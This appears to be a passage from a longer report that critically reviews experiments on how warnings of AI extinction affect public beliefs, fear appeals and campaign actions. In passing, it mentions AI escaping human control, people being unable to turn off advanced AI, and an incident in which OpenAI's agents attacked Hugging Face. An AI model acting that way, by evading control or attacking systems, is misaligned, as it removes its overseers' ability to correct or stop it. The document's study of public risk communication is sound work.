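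It is also unclear which belief changed. For the "capability" question, participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi realised after the first experiment that this might mix up how likely a problem is with how bad it would be, so they added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened.

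In the third experiment, participants rated immediate harms well above existential risks on both capability and likelihood. Even participants who had just read about extinction rated immediate harms higher. Participants rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally, which is surprising if they were imagining human extinction. They may have rated both so high that the scale couldn't show a difference, or they may not have taken the catastrophe literally.

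One result weakly suggests that warnings about existential risk distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale than the control group did. That would be a clear finding on its own, but Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four would be expected to look positive even if the headlines had no effect. After correction for the number of tests, the P value (the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect) was 0.051, just above the threshold.

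The third experiment tested for the same effect and didn't find it. The impact rating rose by 0.11 points, well within chance. The reported figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a drop of 0.42 looks very unlikely in that sample, though a drop of 0.1 is possible. The two experiments also differed in ways that might matter. Half of the people in the second were British, and each person rated only one statement about immediate harms, while people in the third rated all of them.

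The other measures showed either the opposite effect or little effect at all. In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised AI's perceived capability for immediate harms by 0.18 points on the five-point scale, and this result held after correction. In the second, they seemed to raise the perceived likelihood of immediate harms, but that result did not hold after correction. In the third, there was almost no effect on either measure after correction. A story about AI escaping human control might make AI seem more powerful, and therefore more able to do ordinary damage. Some of the increase could also come from simply thinking about AI for a few minutes, since the control group had read nothing.

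The experiments count against the distraction hypothesis as a claim about individual minds. People who read about extinction did not consistently become less worried about bias, misinformation or job losses, at least not straight away. Someone who sees such posts every day for months might still become less concerned about other things, but a single reading can't test that.

Whether warnings of extinction distract institutions from present harms is a separate question from whether they distract individuals. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". A person can rate both kinds of risk nine out of ten, but a newspaper has one front page, a foundation has a fixed budget and a parliamentary committee has a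 limited number of hearings. More attention to extinction could therefore leave less for biased hiring software, even if every voter still cared about it. Natasha Lennard's complaint that talk of extinction helps companies avoid awkward subjects is about this competition for institutions' attention, so no survey of newspaper readers could refute it. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the risks, which forces a choice, but they base their published conclusion on the ratings.

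### Longer texts and harder audiences

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people several articles to read, a much longer warning than a headline. Between January and May 2026, they randomly assigned Americans to one of five reading packets and kept the 815 who passed a comprehension test. Four packets contained neutral explanations of AI. The fifth, which the researchers called "Doomsday", contained excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other large-scale harms. According to one passage, AI's capabilities might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons.

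After reading the Doomsday packet, 97 people had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The team measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The answers on AI's social impact were about 147,000 times more probable if readers' views had shifted than if they hadn't. For safety testing, the factor was about 37. Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence for a shift rather than its size, so the first figure doesn't mean that readers' views changed dramatically.

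The safety-testing result is weaker than it looks. Hou and her colleagues compared the Doomsday readers' answers with their own earlier answers, not with those of people who read neutral packets. They also asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, in a fixed order, so tougher questions the second time could have produced the drop. The social-impact question doesn't have this problem because it was a single question.

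The result on loss of control is the most awkward for campaigners. The team asked, among other things, whether people might become unable to turn off advanced AI, and the evidence was inconclusive about whether the packet had changed anyone's answer. Again, the questions differed before and after, and the sample was small, at 97 people. Still, the warnings clearly made readers gloomier about AI in general, but there was no clear evidence that they convinced readers that people could lose control of AI, the step on which the argument about superintelligence depends.

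The experiment mainly tested a common criticism, that describing AI as "thinking" or "deciding" misleads people and feeds both hype and fear. Hou's team wrote two versions of each neutral packet, one with such language and one without. In the combined results, all but one of the measures suggested that the wording made little or no difference, and the remaining one was inconclusive. What a text claims about AI seems to matter more than whether it uses humanlike language, at least in the first few minutes after reading. The team also reports strong evidence that Doomsday readers used more humanlike language about a chatbot afterwards, but the Bayes factor was only 2.7, and the same paper calls a factor of 2.9 weak.

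People who already know a lot about AI may be harder to persuade. The short passages that hardly changed views in Field's survey came from a randomised experiment with four texts. Three were warnings: the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the difficulty of controlling advanced systems, the computer scientist Bill Joy on the dangers of new technologies, and a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a Wired article that didn't mention extinction.

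Participants rated nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings raised it about as much as the Wired article did. Only 87 of the 111 participants continued past the reading, or about 22 per text if the groups were equal. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Hoes and Gilardi found. It does suggest that one short text rarely causes a large change of view among people who work in the field.

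### Counterarguments and the opinion of experts

All of these warnings were one-sided. On a real platform, a video about extinction may appear next to one dismissing the idea as nonsense, and seeing both could have a quite different effect. An informal test, AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024), encountered this problem. Over four rounds, AI Impacts surveyed about 570 Americans, asking for their p(doom) before and after showing each person one argument about AI risk.

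In the first round, 21 people lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 didn't change it. Many of those who lowered it said they found the argument fairly compelling. The researchers eventually noticed that they had listed counterarguments under each argument, and removed them. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rose by about 1.3%.

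This result is only suggestive. AI Impacts compared separate rounds rather than randomly assigning who saw counterarguments, the first round had only 40 people, and the project calls the work small and scrappy. But if the result holds up, warnings affect people who also hear the other side less than experiments with one-sided warnings suggest. A randomised version would be cheap to run, with one group reading the warning, another reading the warning and a reply, and a third reading neither.

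The test included a dummy argument, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. AI Impacts presented it, like the others, as a reason to think that AI might threaten humanity. It was third worst of the eleven at raising p(doom), but participants rated it third most compelling. People's ratings of how convincing a warning is may therefore be very weak evidence of whether they believe it.

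The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. This is surprising, since campaigners have relied on the authority of experts since the 2023 statement on extinction. A commenter suggested that the argument gave many participants a good reason to lower their estimates, because it mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at around 5%, while participants had started with a median of 11% and a mean of 24%.

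If that is right, an expert's estimate could alarm one audience and reassure another. Evan Hubinger's "above 10%" would sound frightening to someone who had never considered the possibility, but rather moderate to the people who attended the Harvard event on AI risk, whose average estimate beforehand was about 50%. But with 500 people split among eleven arguments, only about 45 read each one, so the order of the arguments could well change if the experiment were repeated.

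The arguments that raised p(doom) most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people building catastrophic tools or moving too fast. Arguments about AI as a rival species or a competent agent with its own goals ranked lower. This fits Quinnipiac's finding that more Americans worry about humans using AI to do harm than about autonomous AI agents.

### An hour at Harvard

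*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports larger shifts, but from a much weaker design. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising common objections, and the audience asked questions for another 13. The analysis covers the 89 of about 180 attendees who answered the same anonymous survey before and after.

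Respondents' mean estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. This gives a better idea of the shift than the median, which rose from 50% to 70%. People had to choose between seven ranges, and a few of them crossing a boundary can be enough to move the median from the middle of one range (40–60%) to the middle of the next (60–80%). In all, 29 people moved up, six moved down and 54 gave the same answer as before. Respondents were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so even the starting figures aren't ordinary estimates of p(doom).

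People who were less familiar with the arguments raised their estimates most. Of the 15 who had previously heard a little about them, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. Among the 32 who knew a great deal, the average rise was three points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. An argument plausibly has more effect on people who haven't heard it before, but the survey asked about prior familiarity only after the event, when a good talk might have made some people realise how little they had known.

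No comparison group answered the survey twice without hearing the talk. Some people might have changed their answer anyway after thinking about the question for an hour. Others may have felt pressure to give a higher number because the speaker plainly wanted one, and anonymity reduces this pressure without removing it. Forty people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because the talk annoyed them, the final sample leaves out some of the people the talk failed to persuade.

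The audience was also self-selected, so its reaction is weak evidence of how someone would respond to the same argument if they came across it by chance in a social media feed. Soares co-wrote both the book and the study, and gave the talk. An independent team would probably have been quicker to look for more ordinary explanations of the rise, though his involvement is no reason to doubt the numbers. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of the design's other limits.

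The organisers could easily have improved the design by randomly assigning half of the audience to answer before the event and the other half afterwards. The two halves would have been alike on average, and because nobody would have answered twice, the people answering afterwards would have had no earlier number to raise or defend.

Other groups in the AI safety movement have used similar before-and-after designs. The Existential Risk Observatory, which claims to have changed 1.8 million minds, asked people to rate their concern about AI from 0 to 10 before and after they saw news items about extinction. In a pilot by Noah Wilson, 52% of participants became moderately or much more concerned after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence, and 56% became more supportive of federal regulation. Neither result includes a comparison group that saw other material, so neither shows how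 much of the change the warnings caused.

### Small effects, measured at once

| Test | Who took part | What they saw | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 people online, US and UK | Five headlines | People who saw none | AI's capability for catastrophe up 0.25 to 0.28 on a five-point scale |
| Hou and colleagues, Doomsday packet | 97 people online, US | Excerpts from three articles | Their own earlier answers | Worse view of AI's social impact; loss of control inconclusive |
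| Field | 111 people with machine learning experience | One passage | People who read a neutral article | None beyond chance |
| AI Impacts, main round | 500 people, US | One argument | Their own earlier answers | p(doom) up about 1.3% |
| Harvard event | 89 volunteers | An hour of talk and discussion | Their own earlier answers | Mean estimate up 6.4 percentage points |

Soares's hour-long talk shifted his audience's answers by about the same share of the scale as five headlines shifted those of online participants. The comparison is crude, because one scale measured the probability of a catastrophe and the other measured AI's capability to cause one. Many people in the Harvard audience also knew the arguments already, so the talk had less to add. The 12-point rise among newcomers may be closer to the effect of a long, well-made case, though that figure comes from only 15 people. To compare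 the formats properly, researchers would have to randomly assign members of the same audience to read headlines or hear a talk.

None of the five tests followed up with participants weeks later. Hoes and Gilardi, who have by far the best evidence on whether warnings change beliefs, measured beliefs immediately after participants read the material. The Existential Risk Observatory claims lasting change, but it has no control group to support the claim.

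Research on political advertising gives a reason to expect the effects of warnings to fade. Alan Gerber and three other political scientists randomised where and when a Texas governor's television advertisements ran in 2006. The advertisements strongly affected voters' preferences, but most of the effect was gone within about a week. The effect of a warning about extinction might last longer, because many people will be hearing the idea for the first time, while voters in Texas already knew their governor. It might also fade faster in someone who never thinks about AI again. For a campaign that wants voters to remember the issue at an election, whether the effect lasts a week or a year matters more than the difference between 0.25 and 0.28.

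### The missing experiment with a creator's video

All of these experiments used text, apart from the Harvard event, and results from one format may not carry over to another. Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) ran two experiments in Germany on how people judge AI as a source of scientific information. Among 862 people who read an article, those given a version about progress trusted AI more than those given one about risk. When people talked to a chatbot instead, the progress framing increased trust only indirectly, by making them less afraid. Since the effect of the framing differed between an article and a chatbot, it could also differ between an article and a familiar person on YouTube.

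The closest experiment to a test of video warnings is *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026), which is about jobs rather than catastrophe. The plan, registered in June, is to show 1,500 people one of three educational videos. One explains how technology can replace workers, another explains how it can make them more productive, and the third covers the Coase theorem, an economic idea with no particular connection to AI. The third video is a better control than no video because every participant then spends a few minutes watching a lesson. The registration contains no results yet, and the plan includes a single survey with no later follow-up.

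No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to watch a creator's video about AI catastrophe, compared them with a control group and asked about their beliefs again weeks later. Such a test would cost very little compared with the grants that pay for the videos. It could use a creator such as Hank Green, whose unrelated science videos could serve as the control, so that both groups would see the same presenter. A different organisation could run the second survey and ask about several issues, so that participants wouldn't guess which answers the researchers wanted.

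Paid participants usually watch to the end, though, while the average view of the "AI 2027" video covered less than a third of it. Researchers could deal with this by sending a random half of a panel a link to the video and letting everyone decide whether to watch. They would then divide the difference in beliefs between the two halves by the difference in how many people watched:

effect on those who watched because of the link = difference in average belief ÷ difference in share who watched

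Suppose 45% of the people who got the link watched the video, compared with 5% of the others, and a month later average p(doom) was two percentage points higher among those who got the link. The estimated effect of watching would be two points divided by the difference in viewing rates (2 ÷ 0.40), or five points, among people who watched because they got the link. This assumes that the link itself changes nobody's mind, which is reasonable if the video's title is dull. An alarming title could affect people who never watch.

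## Message tests: whether fear or hope moves people to act

Someone can come to fear AI and still do nothing about it, so experiments that measure only beliefs don't show whether a message leads to the action campaigners want. Psychologists have studied whether fear leads to action since the 1950s, mostly with warnings about illness, smoking and dangerous driving. They use the term "fear appeal" for a message that tries to frighten people into following its advice.

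### A threat and a way out

In the 1990s the communication researcher Kim Witte combined earlier theories into the extended parallel process model, which is still among the most widely used models of how people respond to frightening messages. According to the model, people first judge how severe a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor or remote, they lose interest. If it frightens them, they consider whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

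People who hold both beliefs tend to deal with the danger, for instance by getting vaccinated. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial on preventing excessive drinking, calls this danger control and contrasts it with fear control, in which people try to manage their fear instead. *Appeal to fear in health care* recounts such reactions, which Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described in 1953. Frightened people may avoid thinking about the subject, turn against whoever raised it, or forget the message and play down the threat.

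Warnings about superintelligence easily convey the severity of the threat, but it is much harder for them to convey efficacy, the sense that acting will help. A vaccine protects the person who takes it whatever other people do, while an email to a senator protects nobody unless many others write too, the senator acts on it, a law passes and companies in other countries also stop. After Jacob Coxon's resignation, the arts reporter understood the threat but asked a colleague what to do about it.

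### What experiments on fear have found

The main evidence comes from Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. It covers 127 articles with 248 separate samples and about 27,000 people. Each study compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. Because the studies used different scales, the researchers converted each result into a standardised difference:

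d = (average of the fear group − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

The average effect size (d) was a modest 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.35. If answers follow a bell curve, the typical person who saw the frightening message ended up closer to its advice than about 61% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect. The average combines effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

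Fear messages that included a statement about efficacy had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those without one. This supports the model's prediction that offering a remedy helps. But messages without a remedy still worked a little on average, so the results don't support the stronger claim that fear without a remedy backfires.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined the two kinds of efficacy information separately across 158 comparisons. Fear appeals did better when they told people that the recommended action works, but telling people that they were capable of taking it made no clear difference. For a video about AI, this suggests spending the last minute on why a letter to a politician might change something, rather than on how easy the letter is to write. This isn't evidence against online tools that make writing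 easier, because those reduce the effort itself.

Individual experiments vary a lot around these averages. In one that Godwin Chu published in 1966, the effect was 0.36 when the message described the recommended action as having low efficacy and 1.71 when it described the action as having high efficacy. In a 2009 experiment on tetanus, the message without an efficacy statement did slightly better than the message with one.

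In the meta-analysis, fear appeals also worked about twice as well for one-time actions, such as getting a vaccination, as for actions people have to keep repeating, such as exercising (effect sizes of 0.43 and 0.21). In the 21 samples that allowed a fair comparison, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones. A creator who has already alarmed viewers probably gains little by adding a more gruesome scenario.

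The evidence on behaviour is thinner than that on attitudes. Bigsby and Albarracín cite an earlier meta-analysis by Gjalt-Jorn Peters and two colleagues, which found an effect on behaviour of 0.11 across eight comparisons, a result that could have been chance. The effect was 0.31 when both kinds of efficacy were high. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found favourable effects on attitudes and intentions, but only one article measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, a frightening flipchart about tetanus did no better than a neutral one.

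Tannenbaum and colleagues also identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire, but that conclusion is about averages, and exceptions exist. *Misinformation lingers in memory* reports that Brendan Nyhan and his co-authors showed people pictures of sick children to persuade them of the value of vaccines, and the pictures strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. The meta-analysis is good evidence on whether fear appeals can work at all, but 202 of its 248 samples concerned health, so it is much weaker evidence on whether they work for a danger that no individual can avoid alone.

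### Seismic's test of 18 messages

The Seismic Foundation ran the most direct test of AI messages. Its earlier five-country survey had found existential risk at the bottom of people's concerns about AI. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They kept the messages similar in length and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

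The survey used a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the person picked the most compelling and the least compelling. Fifteen questions with four messages each make 60 appearances, so each person saw each message about 3.3 times. In its simplest form, a message's score is

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

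Each message appeared about 3,540 times across the whole sample. A message that people picked as best 1,100 times and as worst 600 times would score (1,100 − 600) ÷ 3,540, or about 0.14. A message picked equally often as best and worst would score zero. Analysts often apply a more complex statistical model to the same picks.

Like a ranking, MaxDiff stops people from rating everything highly, but its scores are only relative. Each question produces one best pick and one worst pick, so the scores of all 18 messages must average about zero, and some themes must score below zero. The same ranking could appear whether all 18 messages or none of them would move people to protest.

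Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest.

According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but its rank varied between groups. It was worst or second worst for most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The sample probably included only a little over a hundred people of that age, so the exact rank is uncertain. Still, young adults are the most likely to get their news from creators, so the group that sponsors reach most often may also be the one least put off by the subject.

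### A compelling message is not yet an action

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. But their survey had people pick sentences on a screen, which takes almost no effort, rather than sign an actual petition.

Greenpeace's Project Climate Vote in Britain collected 223,737 pledges from voters but produced only 10,315 emails to candidates, or about one for every 22 pledges. These figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an analysis that compares ControlAI with eight other campaigns.

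Participants in Seismic's own focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the risk with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message on the winning theme, jobs, could therefore be very compelling but lead someone to retrain instead of writing to Congress. The children theme has no such obvious weakness. Its three messages also had the most consistent scores, and it ranked second even among people without children.

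Three messages can easily misrepresent a theme. One of the mental health messages, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that removing it raised the theme's average to zero. Replacing one weak message about extinction might bring a similar improvement. To show that extinction itself is a poor subject, and not just that these three messages were poor, researchers would need to test dozens of messages written by different people, preferably including campaigners who think the subject works.

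The paper's four authors work for Seismic, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a policy organisation. They have a professional interest in the strategy they recommend, but not in playing down extinction, which they regard as a serious risk. They hope that public anger about everyday harms will produce safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that also guard against catastrophes. They admit that such a campaign could achieve only something minor, such as an age limit for chatbots. ControlAI has chosen almost the opposite strategy. On the page about its American work, it declines to support policies that don't address extinction, and gives a moratorium on AI data centres as an example.

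The test also took place nine months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Repeating the survey with the same 18 messages would show whether such a concrete incident made warnings about losing control more compelling.

### Why extinction might come last

The paper offers three psychological explanations for the weakness of extinction messages, but the survey didn't test any of them. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they lack direct experimental evidence for these explanations in the case of AI.

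The first explanation is that people avoid reminders of death. It draws on terror management theory, which holds that such reminders make people defensive and more attached to their existing beliefs. The ranking doesn't fit this very well, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also suggest mass death, yet they did better. When focus groups discussed children, they repeatedly brought up two teenagers who had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as a success in mobilising the public. They explain this exception by noting that many viewers remembered bombed cities from the Second World War, but that explanation relies on personal experience rather than on how people react to death.

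Research on fear appeals gives only limited support to the idea that most people dismiss messages that mention death. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions from terror management theory about such messages, and the data supported none of them. When researchers measured the effect on the same day, messages that mentioned death had a smaller effect than those that didn't (0.16 against 0.34), but the margins of error just overlapped, and the messages came from different studies on different topics. The messages that mentioned death still moved people in the intended direction, which is hard to reconcile with most people dismissing them.

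The second explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. Even educated people make this mistake. But rapid growth in AI's abilities is also the main reason to worry that it will soon take people's jobs. If poor intuition about growth were the main obstacle, it should have made the jobs messages less effective too.

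The third, a lack of personal reference points, fits the results best. Most people have had a job or know a child, but no one has experience with superintelligence. This explanation also agrees with the finding that fear appeals work better when they stress the risk to the reader. But the children theme's success with non-parents suggests that people respond to more than their own circumstances. A 1965 experiment that Tannenbaum and colleagues include also suggests this. A message about a threat to the listener's family changed attitudes in the intended direction, one about a threat to the nation had almost no effect, and one about a threat to the listener changed attitudes in the opposite direction. The comparison for each version included fewer than 30 people, so this is weak evidence at most.

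The explanation may also be simpler. People may find extinction messages less compelling because they think extinction is unlikely or because they see nothing they could do about it. An experiment could separate these possibilities by changing one part of a warning at a time, such as whether it uses the word "death" or whether it offers a credible remedy.

### What gloomy climate messages did

Research on climate change provides better evidence on the difference between talking and acting. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Each person received one randomly chosen intervention or, in the control group, read a literary passage. One intervention was a "doom and gloom" text about the consequences of climate change. Others included writing a letter to a child who would read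 it in the future, and reading about successful collective action.

Afterwards, participants rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes, and said whether they would share a post on social media. Finally, they could do a tedious task to have real trees planted. The task was to search pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and one tree was planted for each page completed, up to eight.

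The gloomy text raised willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other intervention, but it reduced the number of trees people planted. It also lowered support for climate policies among people with low to moderate belief in climate change.

Tree planting may have dropped because people were tired of the survey. The interventions that reduced planting also took the longest, and people who had already spent several minutes on the survey may have wanted to leave. When the researchers adjusted for time, five of the other interventions appeared to increase planting, though some of the negative effects remained. The researchers also suggest that people who have just read about an overwhelming disaster may think planting a few trees is pointless.

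The sharing result also needs care, because people only said they would share the post. The post was a tip about how much a person could cut emissions by eating less meat and dairy, not the gloomy text itself.

More hopeful approaches did a little better on policy. The letter to a future child raised support by 2.6 points out of 100, the largest gain of any intervention, and the intervention on collective action raised support among people whose belief in climate change was already fairly high. But none of the 11 interventions increased tree planting before the adjustment for time, so the experiment doesn't show that hope leads to action that takes effort where fear fails to. In Seismic's test, messages about jobs and children did best when they stated the risk plainly, and worse when they appealed to consensus or told a story.

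Climate change and AI risk are both collective problems that one person can't solve, and the worst harm from both lies in the future. But average belief in climate change in the study was 85.7 out of 100, while the public and experts are divided about whether AI could cause extinction. Someone who wants to help the climate can also do familiar things, such as planting a tree, but an ordinary person has no equivalent way to act against the risk from superintelligence.

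The result on policy support may matter most to AI campaigners, because much of their audience is unsure whether the danger is real. If people respond to warnings about AI as they do to warnings about climate change, an alarming video could spread widely and make doubtful viewers less willing to support a law. However, many people who doubt climate change have rejected such messages for years, often because of their political identity, while many who are unsure about AI have simply not thought about it.

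### Anxiety and fatalism

Campaigners have reason to worry that viewers who believe the warning completely may not act on it. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 99% may see no more point in writing to a politician than someone who puts it at zero. The climate study suggested a milder version of this, that people gave up on planting trees because it seemed futile.

Research on anxiety about AI rarely isolates the effect of warnings. In a 2024 questionnaire study of 300 people, Alkhalifah and colleagues reported that 96% associated AI's rapid progress with a fear of death. That is far above any figure in the national polls, so it probably reflects the sample and the questions more than public opinion. A single questionnaire also can't show whether a video, a news story or a general tendency to worry led to the answers.

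Studies of climate anxiety are larger. In 2021, the psychotherapist Caroline Hickman and her colleagues published a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Fifty-six per cent agreed that humanity is doomed, and more than 45% said their feelings about climate change affected their daily lives. Agreeing doesn't prove that someone has given up, since committed activists often say similar things. But the survey does show that a frightening message about the future, whatever its purpose, can become part of how many young people see the world.

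None of the experiments on AI warnings seems to have measured anxiety or helplessness, although the attack on Sam Altman's home has made people ask whether warnings harm vulnerable viewers. Future experiments could add a few standard questions about anxiety and sleep to their follow-up surveys at almost no cost.

### Letters, calls and signatures

Most counts of the actions people have taken come from the groups that asked them to act. By June 2026, ControlAI was reporting that people had sent more than 195,000 messages to politicians through its tools, up from the 160,000 in its report for 2025.

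These messages are better evidence than a pledge because they are actions. But they don't show that a warning led people to send them, since the senders may already have been worried and glad to have a convenient tool. The Siliconversations video about emailing politicians is still the best example of a warning linked to action. It fits the research on fear appeals because it gave viewers a specific, one-time action to take.

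Letters can influence politicians. *Talking to Congress* describes a study in Michigan in which constituents contacted a random selection of state legislators about a bill. Being contacted raised a legislator's probability of supporting the bill by 12%. This was ordinary state legislation, and a request to stop developing a technology worldwide may be harder to grant.

In Britain, emails have won ControlAI far fewer signatures from politicians than meetings have. By 5 May 2026, 125 members of the British and devolved parliaments had signed its statement, which calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Emails from constituents account for only 4% to 8% of those signatures, according to the analysis of the group's outreach. About half of the politicians who met ControlAI's staff and hadn't already supported the campaign went on to sign. Politicians who agree to a meeting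 are probably more open to the message than those who don't, so the rest of Parliament wouldn't sign at the same rate. Members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI wrote the analysis, and they disclose the conflict of interest.

ControlAI's page also refers to briefings for "over 100 members of Congress and staff", but according to the same analysis, these were for 18 members of Congress in person and staff at more than 90 offices.

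From 2005 onwards, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign persuaded around 200,000 people in Britain to write to their MPs about a climate law, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. By comparison, ControlAI's 30,000 letter writers are spread across two countries, one with five times Britain's population. But a coalition of more than 100 organisations backed the Big Ask, and most people already accepted that the climate was changing.

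Signatures are easier to collect, since signing takes less than a minute and commits the signer to nothing further. More than 130,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. Donations and memberships would be better evidence of commitment, but neither PauseAI nor the other campaign groups seem to have published daily figures showing whether either rose after Coxon's post.

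Campaigners have begun to attach warnings to narrower requests. 5 Calls, a website that gives Americans scripts for phoning their representatives, has a page called *Support the AI Kill Switch Act* that uses text from ControlAI. The page describes recent incidents and the fears of AI company employees, then asks for support for one bill, which would require companies to be able to slow or shut down their models in an emergency. It presents a threat, a remedy and a single action, which is close to what research on fear appeals recommends. The site could test whether fear prompts more calls by showing the warning to a random half of its visitors and only a description of the bill to the rest.
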